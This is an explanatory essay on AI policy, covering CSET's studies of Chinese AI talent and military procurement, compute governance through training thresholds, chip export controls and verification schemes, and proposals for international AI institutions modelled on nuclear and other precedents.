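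The centre's early work was much narrower than Dafoe's agenda. According to EA Forum's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, it planned to spend its first two years on AI and security, particularly national competitiveness and the movement of talent and knowledge. It also studied AI chips, which the United States later placed under export controls. By August 2021 it had more than 50 full-time staff.

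Toner became interim executive director in September 2025, and Cara LaPointe joined that autumn as director of analysis. CSET's annual report for 2025 describes separate teams for cybersecurity, biotechnology, the workforce, governance, military uses of AI and Chinese technology transfer. CSET held a private workshop in the summer of 2025 on AI that does AI research. Its newest project, ATLAS, uses language models to sort the world's scientific papers and spot emerging fields. The study of China is still near the centre of its work, and Toner's first priority for 2026 was more analysis of the American and Chinese technology industries.

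### Do Chinese researchers stay in America?

One of CSET's first large studies, *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States* (2019), addressed a common fear in Washington that American universities were training China's AI researchers. CSET collected the career histories of 2,000 recent AI PhD graduates of American universities and analysed 43,000 immigration records of AI professionals.

About 90% of the international graduates took a job in the United States, and more than 80% stayed for at least five years. The share who stayed was 91% among Chinese graduates and around 75% among Europeans. Of the few who left, less than a fifth went to China. The study found no sign that retention had fallen, but it warned that long waits for permanent residency might reduce it, and recommended easier visas over broad restrictions on foreign students.

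A later CSET study, reported by Axios (2022), covered all the sciences. It found that about 77% of some 178,000 foreign students who earned US doctorates between 2000 and 2015 were still in the country in early 2017, including 90% of the 55,000 from China. These figures were reassuring, but they predated a change in US policy. In 2018 the government began to restrict Chinese students' visas, and prosecutors brought a series of cases against Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed.

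Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed up on researchers in the talent tracker of MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank. The tracker had followed the careers of 675 authors with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

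These studies all measure the share of arrivals who stay, which can remain high while fewer people arrive. If 90 of 100 arriving researchers stay, and later 36 of 40 do, the rate is 90% both times, but the country gains 54 fewer people. Something like this may be happening. Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, Chinese institutions' share of the sampled authors rose from 11% to 28%, while the American share fell from 59% to 42%. The 2022 study noted that more Chinese researchers were staying in China but gave no percentage, so it is hard to tell how much of the shift came from that and how much from China training more researchers.

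A head count also gives every researcher equal weight. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who went back, founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the world's best models that anyone can download and adapt. Some American start-ups now build products on them.

### What the Chinese military buys

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, publishes notices of some of its purchases. In 2021 CSET analysed 343 AI contracts from more than 66,000 purchasing records from 2020. AI accounted for about 1.9% of the PLA's public contracts between April and November 2020. CSET estimated that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the American military. Only 8% of the 273 suppliers were on American sanctions or export-control lists.

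*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) used a larger collection. The researchers searched for keywords, then used language models to identify 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024 and to extract each contract's winner and value. They checked a sample by hand. They found that 1,560 organisations had won at least one contract. They credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations where they could, and looked more closely at the 338 that had won two or more.

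Older suppliers still did best, and eleven of the top fifteen were state-owned companies or research institutions linked to the defence sector. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers were "nontraditional vendors", companies that report no state ownership. These vendors won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. Two-thirds of them were founded after 2010.

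Most of the contracts were small. The 2,090 notices that listed a value totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. That total is far below the earlier estimate of $1.6 billion a year, but this doesn't show that spending fell, because the total covers only contracts with a published price and the earlier figure was an estimate for the whole PLA. The number of notices rose 20%, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, although the study reports the increase as 16%.

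McFaul and colleagues warned that classified purchases were missing from their data and that the public ones might not be typical. Their study also counts a company that hides its state ownership as a nontraditional vendor. They acknowledged that many of these vendors almost certainly had informal or hidden ties to the state, so the number of new and independent suppliers may be much smaller than the study suggests.

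A 2026 sequel, *China's Military AI Wish List* by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examines thousands of the PLA's requests for proposals from the same two years. It finds interest in AI for every domain of warfare, including software to help commanders make decisions and to combine data from many sensors. The requests are good evidence of the PLA's ambitions, but they don't show that anyone knows how to build the systems it wants.

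### Did the research calm the rivalry or feed it?

Before CSET opened, three researchers connected with GovAI had warned about the effects of exaggerating China's strength. In *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, a November 2018 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding reviewed *AI Superpowers* by the investor Kai-Fu Lee. Lee had argued that most of the difficult AI research was finished, that success would now depend on data and hard-working entrepreneurs, and that China had plenty of both.

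The reviewers doubted both parts of that argument. They described deep learning as a long series of small and medium-sized advances that was still continuing, which meant that laboratories doing basic research would keep an advantage. They also thought data was much less like oil than Lee suggested, because a data set is mostly useful for questions close to its subject. Records of which news stories Chinese readers click on, for example, won't help much with guiding a missile. Even Tencent had trouble combining data from its own departments.

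They were equally sceptical of government spending as proof of China's strength. Other analysts had cited its $150 billion semiconductor fund, but the fund had invested only $12 billion in four years. The reviewers argued that exaggerating such advantages encouraged zero-sum thinking, in which any gain for one country is a loss for the other, and that this might push governments to deploy accident-prone weapons too early.

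Toner was a founding member of CSET, and Remco Zwetsloot worked on its talent study. That study fits the essay's aims well, because it replaced a frightening anecdote with numbers and recommended staying open to foreign talent. CSET's military research is harder to classify. In their study, McFaul and colleagues wrote that they couldn't tell whether *military-civil fusion*, China's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into defence work, had caused the trends they found. A month later, McFaul and Bresnick wrote in *Foreign Policy* that their data left "little doubt" that the policy was now a reality. Defense One (2025) went further, claiming that China was working to trick consumers around the world into helping its military, but award notices can't establish China's intentions.

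CSET has also adopted some of the language of competition. It called its 2025 spring symposium "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition", although Open Philanthropy had supported CSET partly out of worry that officials cared too much about technological superiority. But not all of its researchers favour a harder line. When the military study came out, Bresnick complained in a *Wall Street Journal* interview, quoted by CSET, of momentum in Washington towards a "sledgehammer approach".

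Some critics blame think tanks in general. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that zero-sum thinking has taken hold in Washington, including at most of its think tanks. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* instead blames public statements and national plans from both governments. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points to technology executives such as Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, who bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling President Trump that America "must win the AI war".

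CSET can't have started the talk of an AI race, because it didn't yet exist in 2018, when Zwetsloot and colleagues found more than 50,000 Google results for "AI arms race", compared with fewer than 300 before 2016. It probably made the talk better informed and gave people who already favoured restrictions more precise targets, but its corrections didn't change the dominant story. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI action plan "Winning the AI Race", as *The Myth of the AI Race* notes in Foreign Affairs.

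### Earlier judgements and the new Chinese models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with the best American ones, and many people in the West concluded that they had underestimated China. A Chinese essay translated in Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question* claims that few observers abroad had previously thought China could compete. The arms-race talk of 2018 suggests otherwise, as does the 2017 prediction by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, that China would catch up by 2020 and be better by 2025.

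Schmidt's forecast was too early, as the best Chinese model was still 2.7% behind the best American one in March 2026. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment and influence* reports this figure from Stanford's 2026 AI Index. The comparison comes from Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. Lee's forecast that China would soon match or overtake the United States looks better than it did in 2018. His reviewers were right that American laboratories would stay in front, but little in their arguments suggested the gap would be so small.

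Some parts of the index in Ding's 2018 report have held up better than others. He thought China might take a long time to catch up in AI hardware, if it ever did, and in late 2025 Sheehan and Zhuang still judged that the United States had a major edge in advanced chips. But investment proved a poor guide to the quality of models. In Ding's figures for 2012 to 2016, American AI companies received six to seven times as much investment as Chinese ones. By 2025 private investment in the United States was 23 times China's, yet the gap between the best models had narrowed. State funds make China's true total hard to establish, though they would have to be enormous to close a gap of that size.

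Hannas and his CSET colleague Huey-Meei Chang wrote that DeepSeek had led Western observers to take Chinese AI seriously, but also to assume that large models like DeepSeek's were China's only route to human-level AI, even though Chinese researchers were pursuing several others.

Ding has since come to think that comparisons of leading models get too much attention. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he distinguishes a country's ability to invent new technology from its *diffusion capacity*, its ability to spread that technology through the economy. He argues that diffusion matters especially for general-purpose technologies, which have uses in nearly every industry. A hospital can't use an excellent model if its records are on paper and nobody on staff can install the software. Ding finds that China has been slow to adopt earlier information technologies and faces regulatory obstacles,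 so he expects it to have trouble putting AI into wide use.

This argument is mainly about economic power. It is less reassuring about accidents or weapons, because a single laboratory or army could do great harm with a system that most businesses had never adopted. China also adopts some technologies quickly. In 2024 it accounted for 54% of the industrial robots installed worldwide.

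## Compute as an object of policy, 2018 to 2026

Hardware was China's weakest point in Jeffrey Ding's 2018 index, but Ding gave it no more weight than data, research or companies. Other researchers were starting to argue that computing power, or compute, deserved special attention because governments could control it more easily than anything else that goes into AI. By 2024, American export rules and a European law relied on measurements of compute.

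### Measuring compute

Researchers usually measure the compute used to train a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. In May 2018, OpenAI's "AI and Compute" reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. OpenAI later added data going back to 1959, which showed that compute had doubled about every two years before 2012. At that earlier rate, the 300,000-fold increase would have been about sixfold.

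OpenAI counted the operations directly from a system's design where it could. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming that the chips ran at a third of their top speed. It aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three. No one could measure data or algorithms even that precisely, so OpenAI called compute "unusually quantifiable".

Larger samples showed slower growth. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch that compute doubled every 5.6 months between 2010 and March 2023. Over five years, doubling at that rate multiplies compute by about 1,700, compared with about 200,000 when it doubles every 3.4 months. CSET also judged the faster trend unsustainable because of its cost, limited hardware supply and engineering difficulties.

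Two months before OpenAI's post, Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, had asked what hardware meant for policy. He complained that official reports mentioned powerful computers only in passing, as one reason for recent progress. Chip production was more centralised than software or data and easier to monitor, so he thought it gave policymakers "one tangible point of control". He expected export controls and trade policy to play a large part. He also warned that the opportunity might not last, because new methods might need less compute, and anyone who feared losing access to chips would have an extra reason to develop such methods.

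### The chip supply chain

CSET's researchers applied Hwang's general point to specific machines and the countries that made them. Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, identified photolithography equipment, which uses light to print circuits onto silicon, as a key constraint on China's ability to make chips with features of 45 nanometres or smaller. Only companies in the Netherlands and Japan sold the essential machines. Khan raised the possibility of coordinated export controls because a ban by Washington alone might leave those companies free to sell to China.

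CSET's *AI Chips* (2020) estimated that running the same application on older or general-purpose chips, a possible fallback for China, could cost tens to thousands of times more. The report described the concentration of the supply chain in the United States and a few allied democracies as an opportunity for export controls.

Ben Buchanan, also at CSET, gave officials a simple way to think about AI in "The AI Triad" (2020). Its central claim is that machine-learning systems "use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data". CSET's *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong* applied the same three elements to rivalry with China. The triad is useful mainly because it shows that policy can reach computing power more easily than algorithms or data. Companies have to manufacture and ship chips, while researchers publish algorithms and anyone who obtains a data set can copy it.

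### Checking what the chips did

Controlling who gets chips doesn't tell a government what they are used for. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check whether a company or country had broken an agreed rule on training large models:

1. Software built into each chip saves a snapshot of the model's weights at random times and keeps a short digital fingerprint of it.
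2. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors test whether that record would really have produced the fingerprinted weights, using methods meant to keep the data and model confidential.
3. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

Inspectors would only need to examine a sample. Suppose an illegal run uses 1% of a company's chips for a month, and each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average. A chip used all month has a 95% chance of holding at least one snapshot, so a randomly chosen chip has about a 0.95% chance of giving the run away. The chance that k checks all miss it is

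(1 − 0.0095)ᵏ,

which falls to 10% when k is about 240. Checking 240 chips would therefore catch the company nine times out of ten, whether it owned 50,000 chips or a million.

As the world makes more chips, a training run of a given size uses a smaller share of them and gets harder to find. Shavit imagined 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100. Catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere within 30 days would then take some 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector can do 1,000 checks a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, would take about thirty times as many inspectors, so the scheme suits only very large runs.

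Shavit acknowledged that the design had unsolved problems. Manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. The chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, which the software can't reliably distinguish from training, so some chips would have to be exempt. A developer that wanted to cheat would presumably try to get its chips exempted. Treaties on AI training would need something like this scheme, but nobody has yet shown that it works against a government determined to evade it.

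### Four properties

In 2024, Sastry and 18 co-authors brought this work together. They argued that compute is governable because it is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and made by few suppliers, and they rated the other inputs to AI on the same four properties. Five of the 19, including Sastry, listed OpenAI as an affiliation.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
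| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Large clusters are detectable because they need so much electricity. One with 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and its owner needs permits and a connection to the grid. But satellite images don't show what the chips in a data centre are doing, and a state might hide a data centre underground.

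Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep other people from using it. Two users also can't use the same computing power at once. Algorithms are harder to restrict. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed, because anyone who had the mathematics could pass it on.

Chips are also easy to quantify, unlike the skill of an engineering team, because an inspector can count them and look up their speed.

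In 2024 the supply chain for the most advanced AI chips depended on very few companies. TSMC, in Taiwan, made the large majority of these chips, using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, could build. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. This concentration is probably the least secure of the four properties, because it depends on a market that could change, while the others follow from chips being physical objects. By 2023 China had already made a fairly advanced 7-nanometre chip for Huawei's phones.

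Sastry and colleagues described three ways governments could use compute. They could see who is able to build advanced AI, for example through an international register of chips. They could steer resources, for example by paying for academics' computing. They could also enforce rules, perhaps with chips that cannot start a large run until several parties approve it. The co-authors disagreed about which of these uses were desirable. They warned that badly designed controls could threaten privacy, leak commercial secrets or concentrate power, and advised governments to leave small-scale computing alone.

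### How a threshold works

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its main threshold at 10²⁶. For most language models, a good estimate is

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where a token is a word or part of a word. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The model then has to work backwards through the same calculation to learn from its errors, and that costs about twice as much again. The total is 2 × 3 = 6.

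The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is nearly four times the European threshold but well under half the American one. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ with a model of this size. The formula also works for GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. It gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the 3.14 × 10²³ that Shavit lists.

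Under the American order, a developer training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about its training plans and share the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. Companies also had to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster at that limit, running at a third of its top speed, would take about 35 days to reach 10²⁶ operations.

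### Did the research shape the rules?

On 7 October 2022 the United States barred Chinese organisations from buying the chips most useful for AI and tightly restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment and software. CSET had published on both chips and equipment well before then. Saif Khan, who wrote the 2019 brief, and Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, both later held White House posts under Biden. There is no public proof that officials drafted the controls from CSET's work.

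Some evidence also suggests that CSET's research does not fully explain the controls. American officials had been pressing the Dutch government since 2018 to stop ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China, so they knew about this weak point before CSET opened. CSET had also argued that the United States benefits if China stays reliant on it and its allies for the best chips. Refusing to sell the chips gives China a strong reason to end that reliance, although the United States would gain little from the reliance if it never used it as leverage. The equipment controls fit CSET's research better than the ban on chip sales does. The research probably helped officials design and defend equipment controls that some of them already wanted, but this is an inference.

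The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found in interviews that tight control over AI exports was especially popular with security officials and analysts who expected AI to become much more powerful soon. Forecasts of advanced AI therefore seem to have influenced the export debate by late 2024, though this doesn't show that they did so in 2022.

The best evidence for the 2023 order concerns cloud computing. The order required cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented enough computing power for a very large training run. Janet Egan, Lennart Heim and others had already proposed customer checks of this kind to close a gap in the 2022 controls. Egan and Heim also helped write the 2024 paper that points this out, so they have an interest in the claim, but their proposals are public and predate the order.

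It is harder to show who chose 10²⁶ FLOP. Officials seem to have wanted a threshold just above the training compute of any existing model, since no publicly known model had reached it by February 2024. They could hardly have written the rule in FLOP if researchers hadn't already worked out how to estimate a model's training compute from outside the company that built it.

A paper's timing can make it seem more influential than it was. In 2025, the Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem* urged the government to stop exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market under the earlier limits. Shortly afterward, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it the exports broke the rules. Because Nvidia heard from officials before it made the disclosure, they may have made the decision before the paper was published. The administration agreed to let sales resume that summer.

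### Objections and replies

A fixed threshold becomes outdated as training needs less compute. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that once took 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 3 × 10²³ after five years, roughly what GPT-3 used. DeepSeek's R1 was competitive with the best American models, yet it was built on V3, a model that falls below the European threshold. V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, its training took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold.

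One reply is that new dangers will probably appear first in the largest models, so a threshold still gives society some warning. Regulators can also change the threshold. But they would have to lower it to keep covering a dangerous ability that takes less compute to develop than it once did, and raise it to avoid covering dozens of ordinary models as training budgets grow, and they can't do both with a single number.

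Training thresholds also exclude the compute a model uses when it runs. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 100-token answer uses about a hundred times as much compute as one that answers immediately, and none of it counts towards the 10²⁵ threshold. This problem was partly foreseeable. OpenAI noted in 2018 that most of the compute used for neural networks went on running them, and Sastry and colleagues knew that many attempts by a small model could match one attempt by a large one. They argued that serving many users still takes thousands of chips in data centres, which is a decent reason to control chips but doesn't justify a threshold that counts only training.

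Smuggling is the most obvious problem with chip controls. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists it alongside uneven enforcement by allies and the cost to American companies. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that such remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The think tank wants tighter controls, so its figures warrant some caution.

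Defenders reply that the controls can work even if some chips get through. Smugglers charge more and deliver less reliably, and a cluster of 20,000 chips is much harder to hide than a suitcase of them. The narrow gap between the best Chinese and American models in 2026 shows that the controls haven't stopped China from competing, but nobody knows how large the gap would have been without them. Critics also worry that the controls are speeding up China's efforts to build its own chip industry, though others point out that China was working on this long before October 2022.

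Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at Cohere, made the broadest case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, that small models often beat larger ones, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. She thought the thresholds governments had written would probably fail to reduce risk, and she preferred ones that adjust over time and measure more than compute.

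Supporters of thresholds concede much of this. Sastry and colleagues called training compute only a "high-level proxy" for what a model can do. But a regulator can check compute cheaply, often before training starts, and use it to decide which models warrant expensive tests. The AI Act works partly this way. A developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that it doesn't pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below that threshold as posing such risk. This answers Hooker if she objects to compute alone deciding how a model is treated. It helps less with a small, dangerous model, because the regulator might never hear of it.

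### The rules in late 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which ended the federal threshold. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use the same threshold, 10²⁶, and California's law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. Europe's presumption at 10²⁵ has applied since August 2025.

Export rules changed again on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department now requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that rents "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. The department also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it fears that buyers there will divert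 them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

The cut-off for remote access is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the rules' measure of chip speed. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At a third of their top speed, that many chips perform about 8 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, so a Chinese company renting just under the limit would need some 15 months to train a model to the European threshold. It might rent more chips from several data centres, but the limit also covers data centres linked to share work. The limit should hinder large training runs more than everyday use of finished models, which doesn't need all the chips to work together.

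National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that the rule can reach chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to restricted customers. The rule also formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced. The earlier rule would have required licences worldwide and controlled exports of some models' weights. The Commerce Department is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may still change.

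The new rule depends heavily on exporters and data centres checking who their customers are. Supporters of stronger controls want technical checks on the chips as well. The Institute for Progress has called for the government to track chips after export, and the Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify where they are. In one method, a trusted server sends a chip a message and times its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply reaches a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, which rules out Shenzhen and Beijing. This check could expose a smuggled chip, but it would not detect a Chinese company renting a chip in Singapore.

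## Proposals for international institutions and treaties, 2018 to 2026

The United States can restrict chip sales by itself, but it can't make other governments supervise their AI developers. Researchers have proposed many international bodies to address this problem. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, counted 49 proposals for new institutions. Some would require states to do little more than attend meetings, while others would send inspectors into their data centres.

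### Start small or centralise?

In a 2018 paper, Olivia Erdélyi, a legal scholar, and Judy Goldsmith, a computer scientist, proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organisation, where governments, companies and academics would discuss policy and set standards. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), their longer version of the paper, considers whether such a body should make hard or soft law. Hard law is binding, is reasonably precise, and gives a third party the power to interpret and enforce it. Soft law, such as a set of guidelines, lacks at least one of these features.

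Much of Erdélyi and Goldsmith's analysis favoured binding rules, because they expected states to have strong reasons to cheat and thought many governments would lack the expertise to notice. But states were unlikely to give up control over a technology with military uses, and nobody yet knew what the rules should cover. They therefore recommended starting with non-binding guidelines and a neutral host country. They wanted to involve governments early, before each had passed its own laws and would find it embarrassing to reverse them. By 2020 they accepted that an existing organisation might do the job instead of a new one.

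In *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), Matthijs Maas argued from nuclear history that shared norms can slow the spread of a weapon and that organised groups of experts can help bring about arms control. He also argued that complex military systems will have accidents even when people are nominally in charge. This is a problem for campaigners who want "meaningful human control" over each weapon, because a person who can't follow what a system is doing may not be able to prevent an accident.

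In 2018, Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The United States vetoed it at the G7 in 2019, but with the OECD's help the idea became the Global Partnership on AI. The veto showed how easily one government might block a strong central body.

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compared the arguments for a single institution with those for several smaller ones. A central body has more power. For example, negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking World Trade Organization rules. Separate bodies can work against each other. The treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be potent greenhouse gases, and it took decades to fix the conflict with climate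 policy. Taking part in many bodies is also expensive, so poorer states and campaign groups can't send people to every meeting.

But large institutions take a long time to reach agreement. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The round of trade talks that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to reach a 38% cut. A central body also gives corporate lobbyists a single target, and if it fails publicly, governments may be reluctant to try again. It may have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators left most legal obligations out of the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later withdrew.

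States' ability to move negotiations between forums could support either side. It lets them take stalled talks elsewhere, as they did to ban landmines, but it also lets powerful states escape rules they dislike. Cihon and colleagues concluded that a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They suggested monitoring whether the existing bodies contradicted each other, cooperated and filled gaps. That was sensible in 2020, but monitoring takes time, and they expected AI to develop faster than institutions could.

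### What the United States offered in 1946

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) draws lessons for AI from the Baruch Plan. The plan, proposed less than a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, was an ambitious attempt to put nuclear technology under international control.

In March 1946, a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with J. Robert Oppenheimer as its main scientific adviser, proposed an international authority that would own or manage the dangerous parts of the atomic industry, starting with uranium mines. Los Alamos National Laboratory traces the plan largely to Oppenheimer's belief that inspection alone would not work, because inspectors who did no atomic research would not know enough to recognise a new threat.

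Bernard Baruch presented a modified plan to the United Nations on 14 June, telling delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts. Baruch had added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying the bombs first and keeping the veto.

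Each plan put the first risk on the other side. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its bomb project while the United States still had a monopoly. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its weapons before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. Both governments wanted to avoid being the only one without the bomb, so better drafting wouldn't have solved the problem.

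Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure overdetermined, meaning several causes were each enough to produce it. The United States and the Soviet Union had conflicting interests around the world, and their mistrust had been growing since early 1945. By mid-1946 the American administration had given up any hope it had. The negotiations had failed by the end of that year, although *you need to know about the baruch plan* dates the last of the bargaining to 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

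Zaidi and Dafoe's most encouraging lesson is that an idea that normally sounds naive can become official policy when people are frightened enough. Less encouragingly, some of its supporters may be cynical, and their support can disappear quickly. Zaidi and Dafoe think that "realists", who care mainly about national power, may have to support a plan before a government will adopt it. Technical experts can strongly influence such plans, but opponents will call them politically naive. Secrecy makes all of this harder, and policymakers often improvise with poor information.

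They warn that this is a single case, and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. They also list many ways AI differs from nuclear weapons. Once a state has enough protected missiles to retaliate after any attack, more missiles add little, so it gives up fairly little by accepting a limit. There is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful, so a state might give up more every year under a limit. The delegates of 1946 had also seen what the bomb did to two cities, while people negotiating over AI might have to act before anything comparable happens.

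### The designs of 2023

Proposals multiplied in 2023. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) grouped the possible tasks of international bodies into four models. Three of the 11 authors, including Dafoe, worked at Google DeepMind, and two others worked for OpenAI. A month later, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) described one design in detail, an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries.

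| Design | Precedents | What someone has to check | What states have to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | The IPCC | Scientific claims | Findings they may dislike |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Civil aviation and atomic energy agencies | Anything from states' own reports to large data centres | Common standards, perhaps inspectors |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | That powerful models don't leak | Shared costs and control |
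| AI Safety Project | CERN, the physics laboratory | Very little | Costs, and researchers' access to companies' models |
| IAIO | Civil aviation, shipping and money-laundering bodies | Whether national regulators do their job | New domestic laws and trade restrictions |

The commission looks like the easiest proposal to carry out, but it would be harder than the comparison with climate science suggests. The IPCC assessment that Ho and colleagues cite had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 papers, and there was far less research on the risks of advanced AI. Some critics in Maas and Villalobos's survey add that companies restrict access to the data that researchers would need. Governments might also fight over the wording of the commission's reports. At the IPCC, government representatives approve summaries line by line, which gives the summaries authority but would be slow for a subject that changes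 every few months.

The collaborative would develop powerful AI, or buy it from companies, and share it with countries that couldn't afford to build it. Membership could be a reward for accepting safety rules. But a model good enough to find and fix weaknesses in a power grid could also help someone attack one. Sharing it widely would make a leak more likely, but restricting it would make membership less attractive. The safety project avoids most of this problem, but it could draw researchers away from the companies where safety work is most needed.

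Falling training costs make fixed compute thresholds outdated, and they would also be a problem for any institution that tracks large training runs. Inspectors could start by watching a few companies, but they would eventually have to watch hundreds or accept that they could only delay the spread of a dangerous capability.

Maas and Villalobos sorted proposals for international AI institutions into seven models. Most overlap with Ho and colleagues' four, but bodies that stabilise relations between states and respond to emergencies have no close equivalent there. Maas and Villalobos also point out that states increasingly prefer to extend existing institutions, and that the United States has been moving from treaties towards non-binding agreements. People who base proposals on organisations founded in the 1940s and 1950s can easily overlook both trends.

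### How a country would lose its certificate

The IAIO would certify countries and leave companies to national regulators. To qualify, a country might have to license three things: training runs above roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. Suppose a medium-sized country passes these laws and gets its certificate, but its regulator then ignores an unlicensed company that is training a large model in a local data centre. The system would work roughly like this:

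1. The IAIO audits the country. It examines what the regulator does as well as what the law says, finds that nobody enforces the licences, and withdraws the certificate. It can't fine anyone.
2. Other members' own laws then take effect. They stop importing goods that rely on AI from the country, and may also stop selling it advanced chips.
3. A car maker that uses a locally trained model loses its foreign customers, although it did nothing wrong. It now has a strong reason to complain to its government.
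4. The regulator shuts down the unlicensed run. If it lacks staff, the IAIO can send experts or monitor companies on its behalf.
5. The IAIO audits the country again and restores the certificate.

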